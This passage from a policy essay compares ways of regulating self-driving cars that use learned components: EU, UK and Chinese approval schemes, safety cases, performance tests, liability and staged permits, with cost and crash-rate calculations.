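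The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates high-risk AI, but most of its obligations don't apply directly to vehicles that need type approval. A carmaker therefore doesn't need a separate AI Act assessment for its pedestrian detector. Instead, when the Commission writes new vehicle rules, it must take into account the Act's high-risk requirements, such as those on data governance, human oversight and accuracy. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* suggests that Waymo's safety process and Tesla's system for collecting and learning from fleet data can count as risk management systems in the sense of the Act's Article 9, although that article doesn't directly bind type-approved cars.

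This arrangement avoids having two authorities judge the same network under different laws. It also delays detailed rules for learned components until the Commission amends the vehicle legislation, and the phrase "take into account" leaves the Commission plenty of discretion.

### The United Kingdom and China

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an approved vehicle also needs government authorisation as self-driving. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", becomes responsible for how it drives. If no person on board is in charge, the vehicle also needs a licensed operator. The Act's safety principles must aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government set a target of putting the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

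The UK government's *Annex Regulatory Ecosystem* includes independent testing against the operational design domain, safety case reports and monitoring after authorisation. HORIBA MIRA's earlier proposal for low-speed automated vehicles (2023) shows what a safety case report could contain: a description of the vehicles and how they operate, safety analysis, test results, evidence about the management system, and an argument that all of this is sufficient. Splitting responsibility between developer and operator is also useful, because someone has to answer for blocked cameras and badly trained remote staff.

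China relies more on national standards. It marks mandatory standards GB and recommended ones GB/T, and companies may not make, import or sell products that fail a mandatory standard. Its functional-safety standard, GB/T 34590, is recommended. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative told the UN working party in January 2026 that China had based its own automated-driving regulation on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions. Detailed provisions are easier to enforce, but they also face the problem of fixed tests and will need revision more often.

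### Cost, access and rules that freeze a design

Compliance has a large fixed cost, which is hardest for small companies to bear. Suppose the audits, the safety case and the staff to maintain them cost $10 million a year. For a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, this is about 5 cents a mile. For a start-up with 20 cars that each drive 50,000 miles a year, it is $10 a mile. Binding standards could therefore protect companies that are already large. Regulators can reduce the burden by asking for less evidence while a fleet is small and its routes are easy, but a start-up's car can injure a pedestrian as badly as Waymo's can. Mutual recognition helps small exporters, since one approval can replace several.

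Another complaint is that industry writes the standards and the public has to buy them. ISO sells its documents, so a school district would have to pay to find out what ISO 21448 requires of a car near a school bus. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. ISO 26262 isn't a harmonised standard, so the ruling doesn't automatically make it free. A legal duty that people can't read is hard to defend, and the UN publishes its regulations free of charge.

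Industry still influences rules written in an intergovernmental forum. One SAE proposal for the UN guidance would treat a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one. A company might use that wording to argue that illegally passing school buses isn't an unreasonable risk if it happens rarely and injures no one. Regulators loosen texts too. The European Commission proposed removing references to user numbers and statistical sample sizes from the guidance on testing fallback responses, although another of its proposals encourages manufacturers to justify their number of test participants with calculations. Industry engineers often know the technology best, and excluding them would produce worse rules. The UN group publishes drafts and records who proposed each change, which at least lets outsiders follow the bargaining.

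Binding rules can also outlast the designs they were written for. The UN forum had to amend about 90 existing regulations so that they would still work for vehicles with an ADS, including ones without driver controls. Early in 2026, NHTSA asked the public to identify vehicle standards that "stifle design creativity" or obstruct new technology. If a law cites the 2018 edition of ISO 26262, companies must still follow that edition after the next one appears, which may not be until 2028. If the law instead cites whatever edition is current, a private committee can change the legal requirements by revising the standard. Requiring a safety case avoids most of this difficulty because the developer can change its methods and argue for the new ones.

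Software updates create a related problem. Waymo installed its school-bus correction over 12 days. If an authority had needed four weeks to approve it first, the cars would have kept passing stopped buses during that time unless Waymo had taken them off those routes. But an earlier update had caused the fault, and an authority that approved every "safety improvement" without scrutiny would have allowed that update too. A workable rule would allow emergency restrictions and urgent corrections immediately, with a review soon afterwards. It would require prior approval only for changes that expand what the car may do or alter how it drives in general.

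### Paperwork and the shortage of expertise

Consumer Reports' fear that a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" is the most serious of these objections, because everything else in the UN approach depends on the safety case. The people who write a safety case know what reviewers want to read, and a well-funded company can produce more pages than an authority can check. If the reviewer only confirms that each required heading has text under it, the company bears the cost of regulation and the public gets very little benefit.

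Reviewers need to be able to challenge the argument, and few authorities have much experience with neural networks. In a related UN discussion about replacing physical tests with simulation, participants listed the qualifications of authorities and technical services as an unresolved issue, along with uncertainties and safety margins, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a milder sign of strain, NHTSA reported in its July notice that exemption applications for self-driving vehicles often took a long time because they needed extensive follow-up with applicants.

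Regulators can hire outside assessors, but there are few of them, and many get their income from the manufacturers they would assess. An authority could choose the assessor itself and charge the manufacturer a fee. It could also test a few claims thoroughly instead of skimming all of them. A reviewer with one month might pick the claim that a car stays stopped for a school bus, ask for the raw results, rerun some simulations and ride in the car. A company that doesn't know which claim the reviewer will choose has to support all of them properly.

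All of this still depends on the company's honesty, but a company can lose its approval for making a false statement to an authority, whereas a vague claim in a marketing report usually has no consequences.

### Performance tests as an alternative

Regulators could set tests that every car must pass, rather than review documents. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. In Consumer Reports' 2024 survey, 59% of respondents strongly supported a "vision test" for self-driving cars, and another 20% somewhat supported it.

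Tests suit American self-certification because a company can run them and know whether it passed. They apply equally to learned and hand-written software, and passing them doesn't depend on a persuasive argument. A requirement to detect pedestrians at night and in strong glare could expose a badly degraded camera system, even in a driver-assistance car that the UN rules on automated driving don't cover.

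Tests take a long time to introduce, however. In November 2026, a UN group on automatic emergency braking agreed that tests with pedestrians at night were a priority. It plans for the new requirements to take effect in September 2028, with transitional periods until 2030 or 2031. These tests cover one function in a few situations. An ADS has to do everything a driver does, so a complete set of tests would take much longer to negotiate and still couldn't include every road closure. Tests work best as a minimum that a system must meet regardless of its safety case.

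### Liability

Economists have long argued that a company will take proper care if it must pay for the harm it causes. Under this approach, no authority has to understand the software, and the company can choose the cheapest way to prevent crashes. But it works only if the company expects to pay for all the harm. Suppose a weakness will cause $10 million of harm, and victims can prove their case half the time. The company expects to pay $5 million, so it has no financial reason to make a $7 million repair, even though the repair would prevent more harm than it costs.

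Learned components make liability harder to prove, because the victim may need the company's own data to show what the network detected. Settlements can keep that evidence from everyone else, and a start-up may go bankrupt before it pays damages. Liability also does little about danger that hasn't yet hurt anyone. A child who crosses safely just before a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus has little to sue for, so the company gets no warning from the courts that other children are at risk.

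Liability and standards can support each other. A written safety case gives a court a record of what the company knew and promised, and a company that could be sued has a reason to keep that record accurate. This works only if a regulator's approval doesn't shield the company from claims. If it did, manufacturers would have a strong incentive to get unsafe designs approved early.

### Staged permits

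A regulator can also let a fleet grow in steps and decide before each step whether the evidence supports it. NHTSA now does this for some vehicles that don't meet its equipment standards. It first permits a company to run a limited operation, and can later widen or change the terms as the software develops. The agency modelled this process on its research exemptions, under which it approved more than 460 imported self-driving vehicles for over 360 projects between 2016 and 2025.

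The size of each step can follow from the evidence. If a fleet has driven n miles without a serious crash, the 95% upper bound on its crash rate is about 3/n per mile. If the next step allows m more miles, the expected number of serious crashes at that rate is

m · 3/n.

Allowing the fleet to double its total mileage (m = n) limits this number to three, and allowing it to grow by a third limits it to one. A fleet that started with a million miles and no serious crashes could double its total four times, to 16 million. If it still had no serious crashes, it would have shown a lower rate than Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles, since showing this takes about 14 million miles without a serious crash. After a major software release, or a move from city streets to freeways, the regulator would have to give the old miles less weight and might allow a smaller increase next.

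Permits suit learned components better than a single approval does, because they allow for weaknesses that nobody has found yet. They can't justify the first driverless mile, when there are no earlier driverless miles to use as evidence. NHTSA's version also applies only to vehicles that need an exemption, and a robotaxi with ordinary controls may not need one.

A regulator also needs to know how far the cars have driven. NHTSA learns of many crashes through its crash-reporting order, and Consumer Reports wants companies to also report the miles driven with the system engaged, whether the car had left its operational design domain and whether remote staff were involved. Without the mileage, a regulator can't calculate the bound or tell whether a fleet is ready for the next step.
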